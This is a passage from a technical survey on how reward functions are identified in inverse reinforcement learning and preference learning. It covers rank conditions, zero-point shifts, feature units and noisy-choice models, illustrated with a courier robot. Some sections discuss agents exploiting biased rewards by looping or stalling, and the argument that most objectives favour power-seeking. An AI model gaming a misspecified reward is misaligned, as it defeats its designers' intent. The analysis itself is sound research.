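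Rolland and colleagues studied a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The model has 400 states, each combining one of 20 levels of capital with one of 20 levels of productivity, and the firm's choices do not affect productivity. They observed the firm in two environments that differed only in how much productivity fluctuated. Without features, there are 800 unknowns, the values of the 400 states in each environment. A rank of 799 would determine them up to the unavoidable constant, but the rank was only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital after depreciation, and investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The three weights brought the number of unknowns to 803. The rank was also 803, so only one set of weights fitted, and their program recovered it.

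This success looks fragile, however, because the model as written fails the condition that its 400-state version passes. In the model's equations, next period's capital is K′ = (1 − δ)K + I, where δ is the depreciation rate and I is investment. Taking v = K gives the shaping term K − γK′, which is a combination of the second and third features, (1 − δ)K and I. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would lead to the same behaviour as the true ones in both environments. The 400-state version presumably passes because it rounds capital to 20 levels, so the equation for K′ no longer holds exactly.

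Rolland and colleagues themselves warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors when a program has to estimate the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues suggest checking how well conditioned the equations are, or roughly how far they are from losing rank.

### Comparisons

In the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, the exact probability that a person prefers one option to another determines the difference between the two options' rewards. If the reward is linear, each pair of options therefore gives one equation, w·(φ₁ − φ₂) = a known number. These equations determine the weights if and only if the feature differences span the whole k-dimensional space, which takes at least k comparisons.

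Suppose β = 1 and the person prefers A to C 88% of the time. The difference in reward is then 2, so 4a − 6b = 2. The values a = 2 and b = 1 satisfy this equation, but so does any other pair on the line (2, 1) + t·(3, 2), including a = 0.5 and b = 0, which describes someone who cares only about time. A person with the first pair of values prefers C to B, with rewards of −14 and −15, while a person with the second prefers B to C, with rewards of −2.5 and −3. More comparisons of A and C would not show which pair is correct, but comparing A and B would. A person with a = 2 and b = 1 chooses A over B 95% of the time, which gives 3a − 3b = 3, and the two lines cross only at the true values.

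How often a person makes mistakes gives information about the size of the difference between two options. A perfectly reliable person would be less informative, because each answer would give only an inequality, and the program could again narrow the weights only to a cone. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the precise form of the noise.

What can be learned also depends on what the person compares. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people can compare any pieces of trajectories, down to single steps, no shaping ambiguity remains. Comparisons of complete trajectories still allow shaping by any potential that is equal at all the starting states. In the corridor, a step forward has 0.9 more of the progress feature than standing still, so comparing those two steps reveals the feature's weight. But two endless trajectories that both start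 10 metres from the ward have the same total of that feature, so comparing them reveals nothing about its weight.

Combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone if each rules out some objectives that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues find that most popular kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments.

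### Several environments or several people

If the same reward drives behaviour in two environments, an undetectable change to it has to be a shaping term in both:

u·φ = v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over each environment's own transitions. Few functions satisfy both equations unless the environments are alike. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or sometimes just two people with different discount factors, determine an unrestricted reward up to a constant. The corridor shows how a second discount factor can help. If the progress feature stays fixed at d(s) − 0.9·d(s′) and we observe someone with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, the feature equals a shaping term minus 0.4·d(s′) for that person. A large weight on it therefore makes them hurry to the ward.

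Rolland and colleagues expressed the requirement as a rank condition. With n states and two environments, the rank must be 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states each, the rank was the required 35 every time. On a grid of 100 cells, changing how often the agent slipped was enough to meet the condition, and so was changing only the discount factor.

A designer does not always need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also tried a windy grid, where the reward is never identifiable because the wind is exogenous. Once they had observed experts under four different wind patterns, observing more experts added no information. Yet every reward that fitted those four experts also led to optimal behaviour under any other wind pattern.

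If people act optimally, each environment restricts the weights to a cone, and the true weights lie where all the cones overlap. The courier who always takes A has a/b above 1.5. If the hospital opens route E and the courier stays with A, then a/b must also be below 4. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who is free to design the environments can narrow down the rewards quickly. The first few environments offer choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst states. Later environments let the agent choose, in every other state, between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent is indifferent determines that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of these later environments halves the range of α for all states at once, so the number of environments grows as log(n/ε),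 where n is the number of states and ε is the allowed error.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also tried a setting where the experimenter could only place walls in a maze of 100 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, the largest error in any cell's inferred reward averaged 0.27. Randomly chosen mazes left an error of 0.97 at best. With a single maze, even the best of the many they tried left an error above 5.

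*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) applies the idea to softmax experts and linear rewards. For each available environment, its program estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a change in each direction of the weights. Shaping terms produce no response, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can help determine them. The program then requests a demonstration in the environment that should reveal the most about the least certain directions. In a test with 100 mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal. These are informative because an expert who wanders at random in one shows that all the cells within reach are equally rewarding.

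Villin and colleagues also prove that when the program applies its learned reward in a new environment, more demonstrations reduce only part of the possible loss. They don't reduce the part due to directions of the weights that none of the available environments reveal.

### When the true reward is outside the span

All these guarantees assume that the program has the right model of how rewards lead to choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible to satisfy this assumption in full, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. When the reward is unrestricted, the fit to the data won't show that a softmax model is wrong. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, every policy that gives each action some probability is a perfect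 softmax response to some reward, including the policy of a person who doesn't choose that way.

The guarantees for weights also require the true reward to lie in the span, and meeting the rank condition is no evidence that it does. Take the person from the previous section who judges each trip by the larger of its two numbers, and suppose that this person makes softmax choices among A, B and C. The exact probabilities show that B is better than A by 3 and better than C by 1. With minutes and metres as the features, exactly one pair of costs fits, a = −2 and b = −1, and it fits perfectly. Both signs are wrong. Then the hospital opens route D from the earlier example:

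| Route | Minutes | Metres | Person's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | −8 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | −5 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 2 | −6 | 14 |
| D | 3 | 4 | −4 | 10 |

The person likes D best, but the learned reward ranks it last. Two features were enough to reproduce any differences among three routes, so no one could have detected the mistake from the data.

With D in the data as well, no pair of weights fits all the differences. In Shehab and colleagues' terms, the policy-preserving rewards and the span no longer intersect. Any weights a program returns are therefore a compromise. EconIRL describes the usual compromise as a projection, which picks the weights with the smallest weighted squared error over the observed differences in reward. The result depends on how much each difference counts in that error, so two programs with the same features can return different weights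 for a minute and a metre if their data contain different mixes of the same person's choices.

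## What changes when the zero point of a feature is moved?

Two designers can record the same quantity from different zero points. For example, one sensor might subtract the usual background reading while another leaves it in. Moving the zero point adds a constant c to the feature at every step, so if the feature has weight w, each step's reward changes by wc. This is harmless if all the options have the same number of steps, but often harmful otherwise.

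### Shifts that cancel

Suppose a person compares two clips of a robot, each n steps long. The shift adds nwc to both totals, so neither their difference nor the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that equal-length comparisons therefore contain no information about a constant added to the reward. That information is unnecessary if the robot's tasks also have a fixed length.

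In an endless task with discounting, the shift adds the same amount, wc/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy, just as the constant feature did in the previous section. With γ = 0.99, a shift that raises the reward by 1 per step raises every policy's value by 100.

Moving the zero point can still make the best policy harder to find. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Centering* that an algorithm has to learn the large amount added to every state's value separately for each state, and small errors in it can hide the differences that matter. They tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on deciding which jobs a group of servers should accept. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward changed the learning curve substantially. The curves became nearly the same when the algorithm also estimated the average reward and subtracted it, a method called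 centring. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) likewise found that centring completely removed the harm from a large common offset.

### Trips of different lengths

Centring can ruin a task that ends. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centring turns every reward into 0, and wandering forever becomes as good as going straight to the goal.

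Now suppose the courier's sensor adds 2 to the metres reading in every minute of a trip:

| Route | Minutes | Metres close to patients | Shifted metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 14 |

If metres are the only feature and the robot tries to keep them low, the shift changes the best route from C to A. It adds two metres to a route's total for every minute the route takes. The shifted totals equal the weighted totals that the three routes had with a = 2 and b = 1, so a designer who left time out of the objective has put it back in with a weight nobody chose.

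Shifting the zero point in the other direction rewards the robot for taking longer. Together, the three routes cover 15 metres in 13 minutes, or about 1.15 metres a minute. If the designer centres the feature by subtracting 1.15 from each minute's value, C still has the lowest total of the three. But each minute spent away from patients now counts as −1.15 metres, so the robot would get an even lower total by circling in an empty corridor and never delivering the samples.

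Including minutes as a feature can undo the shift. Write m for the original metres and m′ = m + 2·minutes for the shifted ones. Then

−a·minutes − b·m = −(a − 2b)·minutes − b·m′

so a penalty of a − 2b on minutes reproduces the original reward. For a person with a = 1 and b = 2 this penalty is −3, which is a bonus of 3 for every minute.

A designer might well forbid such a bonus, since nobody at the hospital wants delays. But if neither penalty can be negative, A is at least as good as B and C under every permitted pair of weights, because it has the lowest total on both features. The person with a = 1 and b = 2 chooses C more than 99% of the time when β = 1. Among the permitted weights, those choices are most probable when both weights are zero, which gives all three routes the same reward.

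### Evidence from learned rewards

Knox and colleagues encountered this problem with data from people. Paid participants compared three-step clips from a delivery game on a grid, which gave 50 points for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and a small penalty for most moves. In the first batch, both clips in every pair had the same number of moves before any ending, so the answers seemed to give no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. The usual model, which assumes people compare total rewards, led to a policy that scored −12.7 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

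They then added pairs in which one clip ended sooner than the other, and counted the missing steps as worth 0. Removing only these pairs from the full data set brought the score back to −12.7. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested the same explanation by adding 50 such pairs, with computer-generated answers, to other data sets, and the results supported it.

Knox and colleagues also tried a model in which people judge each clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play. This model scored 0.999 even without the extra pairs. A constant added to every step can change the best play and therefore the answers this model predicts, so the data can rule that constant out.

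Counting the time after an ending as worth 0 is itself an assumption, and Knox and colleagues note that it may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other useful work. It also didn't fully solve the problem in their follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), which looked at loops, or paths that return to their starting state. In a task without discounting or chance, an agent that can find a loop with a positive total never needs to finish, but if every loop has a negative total, it always does. They compared using a learned function as a reward with taking the action it rated highest in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

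Some methods for learning from demonstrations fix the sign of the reward in advance. In adversarial imitation, a network estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the program converts D into a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that one common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent can gain reward by taking extra steps. In the paper's example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The two steps earn about 0.30 and 0.48, for a total of 0.77 with γ = 0.99. An agent that goes back from state 2 to state 1 before finishing earns roughly nothing for the step back, but it earns the 0.30 twice and ends with 1.06. Another common formula, log D, is never positive and has the opposite bias, toward finishing early.

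This bias can also make a method look better than it is. According to the documentation for `imitation`, a software library for reward learning, a program can solve two popular test tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole, by learning only the sign of the reward. By default, several of the library's algorithms cannot be trained on tasks of variable length. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the bias directly with two tiny tasks in which the agent can stop early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a program that always continues or always stops early fails one of them.

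Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the time after an episode ends, instead of assuming that reward is 0. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can still fail when a task has several possible endings and only some count as success.

The library recommends giving every episode the same length. For the courier, this would mean observing every trip until minute 6, with the faulty sensor still adding 2 each minute after the robot arrives. The totals become 20, 17 and 14, and C is best again. This works here because the true number of metres is 0 once the robot has arrived. If the robot waited beside a patient's bed, observing it for longer would change the objective.

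### Penalties on large weights

Many programs penalize large weights to keep the estimates stable. This penalty can make the result depend on the zero point even when another feature could compensate for the shift.

Take the person with a = 2 and b = 1, for whom A is better than B by 3 and better than C by 2. Suppose a program knows these differences exactly and minimises the squared errors plus the squared weights. With the original metres, it minimises

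(3a − 3b − 3)² + (4a − 6b − 2)² + a² + b²

and gets a ≈ 0.83 and b ≈ 0.14. With the shifted metres, writing a′ for the penalty on minutes, it minimises

(3a′ + 3b − 3)² + (4a′ + 2b − 2)² + a′² + b²

and gets a′ ≈ 0.23 and b ≈ 0.65. Converted back to the original features, a = a′ + 2b ≈ 1.53. So a minute costs as much as 5.9 metres in the first case and 2.3 in the second, when the true figure is 2.

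Route E, which takes 1 minute and passes 12 metres of patients, is better than A whenever a is more than 4b. The robot therefore takes E under the first estimate and correctly stays on A under the second.

The shifted version does better here by luck. In terms of the original costs, its penalty is (a − 2b)² + b², which favours a = 2b, the person's true ratio. For someone with a different ratio, it could easily do worse. One remedy is to leave the weight on minutes out of the penalty, which is then b² in both versions, so both give the same estimate of the person's costs.

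When the data don't determine the constant at all, a penalty on large weights can be enough to fix its value. Knox and colleagues list earlier papers that relied on such penalties, on normalising the rewards, or on squashing them into a fixed range, and criticise these papers for not discussing what this assumes about the person's objective.

### The centre of a squared feature

Adding a constant inside a non-linear feature can change which preferences the feature can express. Suppose the robot drives along a corridor 3 metres wide, and x is its distance from the left wall. The designer guesses that people want it in the middle and uses (x − 1.5)² as the only feature. A negative weight means "stay near the middle" and a positive weight means "stay away from the middle", but no weight can express a preference for any other target.

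Suppose the nurses actually want the robot half a metre from the left wall, where it blocks nobody. When asked to compare x = 0.5 with x = 1.5, they choose 0.5. Only a positive weight fits that answer. But with a positive weight, the reward is highest at the two walls, which are farthest from the middle, so the robot would scrape along one of them. It could be either wall, because the reward is the same on the left and right.

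Using x and x² as separate features solves this. With weights w₁ on x and w₂ on x², and w₂ negative,

w₁x + w₂x² = w₂(x + w₁/(2w₂))² − w₁²/(4w₂)

so the reward is highest at x = −w₁/(2w₂), which can be anywhere. The nurses' target corresponds to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Measuring x from another point now only changes w₁ and adds a constant to the reward of each step, and that constant matters only if trips differ in length. A penalty on large weights brings the zero point back in, though. If the designer measured x from a point 100 metres to the left, the same target would need w₁ = 201, and a penalty on the squared weights would strongly discourage it.

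Shifting a feature can also matter when it appears in a product. Since (x + c)·y = xy + cy, shifting x by c is harmless only if y is itself a feature, so that its weight can offset the extra term cy.

### A common zero for different situations

Language models are often trained with a reward model, which scores each response to a prompt. The reward model's training data usually consist of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes none of the predicted preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. This matters when choosing the best answers from a collection that covers many questions, but not when choosing the best of several answers to one question.

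Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on 378 prompts with four responses each. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers kept the top 30% for each model. The selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then tried to give the prompts a common zero by subtracting from each score the average score of twelve other generated responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

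The subtraction treats the average generated response as equally good for every prompt, which discards useful information about which prompts had better responses. Three of the six models had been trained on comparisons, which don't fix a common zero across prompts, yet their raw scores still contained some of this information, probably because a single network scores every prompt and tends to give similar text similar scores.

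Human ratings can supply the missing level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without a term that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. For the larger of two model sizes, the term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118, but accuracy within prompts fell from 76.1% to 75.3%. A preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with raw scores and those fine-tuned on data selected with centred scores, so the practical benefit of better selection is still uncertain.

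Another way to set the level is to fix the reward of one reference action. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that this is enough to make the reward that best fits a set of preferences unique. Economists often use an outside option, such as buying nothing, and set its reward to 0. EconIRL's version for linear rewards uses only the difference between each action's features and the reference action's, so any shift shared by all actions in a state cancels out.

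The choice of reference action can be wrong. Suppose a courier robot's reference action is waiting at its dock, which has no penalty at night but a penalty of 5 during the day, when the dock blocks a doorway people use. Setting both penalties to 0 makes every daytime trip look 5 better than it is. The robot would still choose the right route at any given hour, but it might make deliveries during the day that it should have left for the night.

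van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, allow a more general anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. They also show that some questions need no anchor. If a person makes softmax choices, the logarithm of each action's probability can stand in for the reward when comparing the long-run values of two policies in the same environment. The true reward differs from it only by a shaping term, which adds the same amount to both values.

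For language models, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use anchors for individual responses. Their model gives each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much people disagree about it. Comparisons leave the level of r open, and also the common scale of r and s. To fix both, they add labels for whether a response exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher one τ₂. If the probabilities of exceeding them correspond to z₁ and z₂ on the standard normal curve, then

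s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has a 97.7% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. Then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. The zero point is the same for every prompt because the thresholds are.

Fang and colleagues generated the labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, with thresholds set at fixed percentiles of those scores. However, if one of those reward models learned only from comparisons within prompts, its scores have no guaranteed common zero across prompts, and the labels can't supply one.

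## What changes when the units of a feature are changed?

A designer who records distance to patients in tens of metres instead of metres divides that feature by ten. Multiplying its weight by ten cancels the change, so the features can still express the same objectives. If the data determined the weights completely, a program would infer the same reward in either unit. But most programs limit the length of the weight vector, start from a prior over weights (a probability for each weight vector before any data arrive), or measure the distance between two courses of action. These operations treat a minute and a metre as interchangeable, so their results depend on the units.

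### The overall size of the features

In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying every feature by the same number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number. The person who chooses route A over route C 88% of the time would almost never choose C if the features were ten times larger and the weights stayed the same. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell whether the features are larger or the person is more reliable.

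Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, make use of this equivalence. They study how a leader, such as a ranger patrol, can infer what a follower, such as a poacher, wants from the follower's responses. They assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. A designer whose longest feature vector has length R can always satisfy this by dividing every feature by R and multiplying the follower's rationality parameter by R. (This settles only the overall size. A minute still stands in the same ratio to a metre.)

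Anyone who simulates people making noisy choices has to choose a scale for the reward for the same reason. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* rescales the true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9. With a larger scale, the simulated people would have chosen the higher-reward option more often.

The overall size of a candidate reward also matters if a program scores the reward by how far the expert falls short of the best policy under it. For example, the porter's shortfall fell from 6.9 to 0.69 when both costs were divided by ten.

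Dividing the expert's value by the best value removes the effect of scale, but the ratio still depends on where zero is set. Suppose someone with a = 2 and b = 1 always takes route C, at −14, when A would give −12. The ratio only makes sense for positive values, so a constant has to be added to both. Adding 20 gives 6/8 = 0.75, while adding 30 gives 16/18, or about 0.89. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that any score based on the two values alone must depend on the scale or the zero point, unless it only indicates which value is larger. A suitable multiplier and constant turn any two unequal values into 1 and 0, so a score that depended on neither would be the same for every such pair.

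A third policy can supply the missing scale. In the previous section's delivery game, random behaviour scored 0 and the best policy scored 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change those scores, and neither does adding a constant that shifts every policy's value equally. But how serious a shortfall looks then depends on how badly random behaviour does in that environment.

### Matching an expert in the wrong units

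Abbeel and Ng guarantee that if the learner's feature totals are within ε of the expert's, and the true weight vector has length at most 1, then the learner's value is also within ε of the expert's. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, objected that this assumes the designer knows the correct scale of every feature.

Their example has two features with true weights of √2/2 each, so the weight vector has length 1. The expert's feature totals are 0 and m, where m is positive, and the learner's are −ε and m. (The printed version gives the learner 0 for the second total. That contradicts both the stated distance of ε and the formula that follows, which require the second totals to be equal.) Now suppose the person actually cares about λ₁ times the first feature and λ₂ times the second. The learner's value divided by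 the expert's is

1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·(ε/m)

With ε = 0.01 and m = 1, the learner gets 99% of the expert's value if the scales λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. If λ₁ is 1,000 and λ₂ is 1, the learner's value is −9 times the expert's.

The theorem is still true. The true weights on the recorded features now have length 707, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 7.07, and that is the loss that occurs. But the assumption that the weights have length at most 1 is false, and a designer can't check it without knowing how much each unit matters to the person.

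The porter's ten trips averaged 2.7 minutes in time and 7.1 metres in closeness to patients. If a program stops when its totals are within 0.1 of these, it has to match the porter's closeness to within 10 centimetres. If the designer records closeness in kilometres instead, every route is already within 0.006 of the porter's figure, so the program matches the time without taking closeness into account.

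Neu and Szepesvári tested the effect on a 10-by-10 grid where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five randomly constructed features, with random weights between −1 and 1. The usual data set was ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. They compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with three methods that adjust the weights step by step until the resulting policy resembles the expert's. The error is the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, with each state counted by how often the expert visits it. The table gives the mean error, with the spread in brackets:

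| Method | Original features | Linearly transformed | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| RPROP (adaptive step sizes) | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |

The max-margin error rose by about half after the transformation, which is small compared with the spread in the original runs. The contrast between plain and natural gradients is clearer. The error grew more than twentyfold with plain gradients and fell from 0.0051 to 0 with natural gradients. Natural gradients should be unaffected by such transformations, so this drop is probably due to chance or the finite size of the steps.

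The transformation also did more than change units, because it multiplied the features by a random matrix with entries between 0 and 1, making each new feature a mixture of all five old ones. The true reward remained in the span of the features. The perturbation added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, which generally takes the true reward out of the span, so the last column mostly measures how much inadequate features worsen the results.

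A second test used a sailing problem with true weights of −1, −2, −3, −4, −100,000 and −3. When the weight vector is scaled to length 1, every weight except the fifth is at most 0.00004 in size. Natural gradients again reproduced the expert's actions better than max margin did. This fits the argument about units, but the test didn't compare different scalings of the same features.

Plain gradients depend on the unit because a gradient method moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the error. If a feature becomes c times larger, so does the slope with respect to its weight, and each unit of that weight now has c times the effect. The feature's influence on the reward therefore changes c² times as fast. Switching from metres to tens of metres makes the program learn about closeness a hundred times more slowly. Neu and Szepesvári found that plain gradients still reached good solutions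 eventually, so in this case the unit mainly affected the speed.

The natural gradient method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. Rescaling a feature changes the weights but not the policies they can produce, so with very small steps the program passes through the same policies whatever the units. The method needs a measure of distance between policies. Neu and Szepesvári summed the squared changes in action probabilities over all states and remarked that other choices would work too. Under their measure, splitting one cell of the grid into two identical cells makes behaviour there count twice.

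### What a program assumes before it has data

Suppose a designer knows only that the courier's two costs are positive, and treats every direction of the weight vector from "only minutes matter" to "only metres matter" as equally likely. These directions span 90 degrees. Route A is best when b/a is below 2/3, which holds for the first 33.7 degrees, or 37% of the directions.

If the designer measures closeness in tens of metres, the penalty per unit is ten times larger, so A is best when the ratio of the recorded weights is below 6.67. That covers 81.5 degrees, or 91% of the directions. With centimetres, A is best in 0.4% of the directions. The routes are the same in all three cases, and each designer might describe their prior as neutral.

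Current methods make similar assumptions. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* treats only the direction of the weights as meaningful, so their overall size doesn't matter, and starts its search from a cube in which every weight is between 0 and 1. For the courier, this cube is a square, which the first question should cut in half. The line a = b does this, so the question amounts to whether a minute is worth more or less than a metre. In the other unit, it becomes whether a minute is worth more or less than ten metres.

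Enough questions would correct a bad start, but the unit also affects when the program stops. The paper's driving example measures time in seconds and cost in dollars. For a person who values an hour at $20, a weight of 1 on dollars means a weight of 0.0056 on seconds. If the program stops once it has estimated the weight on seconds to within 0.01, its estimate of an hour's value could be anywhere from $0 to about $56. If time is measured in hours, the weights are 1 on hours and 0.05 on dollars, and an error of up to 0.01 in the dollar weight gives a range of about $17 to $25.

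One version of *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* limits the sum of the absolute weights to a number B, so it adds a weight per minute to a weight per metre. The program asks about the pair of imagined trajectories whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Before any answers arrive, that difference can be as large as B times the pair's largest numerical gap in any one feature, in either direction, so the program picks a pair with a large gap. If a designer changes metres to centimetres and rescales the range of imagined values to match, the gaps in closeness become 100 times larger, and the program asks about closeness first.

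The unit can still have an effect after the person's first answer. Suppose a person chooses C over A once, and a program looks for weights that make this choice probable while penalising the squared length of the weight vector. The best weights point in the direction of the feature difference, φ(C) − φ(A), because any perpendicular component would increase the penalty without making the choice more probable. C takes 4 minutes longer than A and passes 6 fewer metres of patients, so the weights are proportional to (4, −6).

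In tens of metres, the difference is (4, −0.6), and so are the weights, up to a multiple. Converted back to metres, this is (4, −0.06). Dividing the feature by 10 has divided its influence by 100, the same squared effect as with gradients. Both fits include a liking for delay, since C happens to be slower, but in the second there is little else. Suppose the robot could also take a detour of 10 minutes past 10 metres of patients:

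| Route | Minutes | Metres | Reward with weights (4, −6) | Reward with weights (4, −0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | −40 | 7.5 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 12 | 23.9 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 | −20 | 39.4 |

The second robot takes the detour, which is slower than C and passes patients for five times as many metres. More comparisons would reduce the penalty's influence on any combination of features that varies enough across them.

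### Claims about "most" objectives

According to one argument about advanced AI, most objectives tend to favour actions that keep an agent's options open, because more of the possible best outcomes then remain within reach.

An agent can go left, where it can reach only a triangle, or right, where it can reach a circle or a star. It maximizes its long-run average reward per step, and each shape has a feature that is 1 when the agent is on that shape and 0 otherwise. There are six ways to assign any three different weights to the shapes. The largest weight falls on the triangle in two of them and on the circle or star in the other four, so two-thirds of the reordered objectives favour going right. If some weights are equal, going right is optimal for at least two-thirds of them.

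This reasoning seems to avoid the problem with priors, because it holds for every set of weights and doesn't need a probability for any of them. However, it depends on a symmetry in which swapping the labels of two features turns what the agent can get on the left into something it can get on the right. With the original features, the left offers (1, 0, 0), and swapping the first two labels gives (0, 1, 0), which is the circle.

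If the designer records the triangle as 10 instead of 1, the left offers (10, 0, 0), and the same swap gives (0, 10, 0), which the agent can't get anywhere. The general guarantee no longer holds, and the answer depends on which weights are plausible. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, all six orders favour the left, because even a weight of 1 makes the triangle worth 10. With weights of 1, 5 and 100, four of the six still favour the right. If each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of objectives that favour the right falls from 2/3 to 1/15.

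The obvious value for a yes-or-no feature, such as a shape, is arguably 1, but the right scale for a quantity is less obvious. If an agent's reward depends on how much iron and coal it has stored, the designer could count either one in single blocks or in stacks of 64. Swapping the two weights gives a different objective in each case, so which objectives count as "the same weights in another order" depends on the units.

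Conclusions that depend only on the signs of the weights still hold when a feature's units are rescaled by a positive factor, because the signs stay the same. For example, if any stored resource has a positive weight, the agent gains by surviving to collect more of it, and if every weight is negative, the agent does best by discarding everything it has stored.

This whole approach also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a trained agent will have the goal its reward function describes. In training, rewards often work more like a learning rate for each piece of data, determining how strongly an action is reinforced, and the resulting agent may not pursue reward at all. If so, we would learn little about trained agents by counting reward functions, whatever units the features are in.

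### How similar are two courses of action?

Some models of human choice measure distances between the features themselves. The standard noisy-choice model has a known problem with near-duplicates. If a person can go left or right around an obstacle and likes both equally, the model predicts a 50% chance of each. Adding two more routes on the right that are almost the same as the first lowers the predicted chance of going left to 25%, although the person faces much the same decision.

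Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each option's usual share by the number of options that resemble it:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / Σ s(path, other path)

The sum covers all the available paths, including the path itself. The similarity s is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two paths' features, proportional to exp(−distance²/2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

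They tested the model online with 77 people. Of the 40 who saw one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. The other 37 saw the same left route and three similar ones on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For this second group, the standard model had predicted 23% and the new one 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the standard model's prediction but not from the new model's. This is fairly good evidence that people group similar routes together, though the choice they faced was very simple.

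The similarity measure has one bandwidth for all features, and the program chooses it to fit the spread of the available paths. If every feature becomes ten times larger, so does the bandwidth, and nothing else changes. Changing the unit of only one feature does change which routes count as similar. When that feature is measured in tens of metres, the courier's route B is at a distance of 1.04 from C and 3.01 from A, so B and C look like versions of the same route. When it is measured in centimetres, the differences of a few minutes between routes barely affect the distances, and B is almost exactly as far from A as from C.

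Suppose a person likes all three routes equally. With units of tens of metres and a bandwidth of 1, the model predicts that this person takes A 44% of the time, B 28% and C 28%. With centimetres and a bandwidth of 300, it predicts 36% for A, 28% for B and 36% for C.

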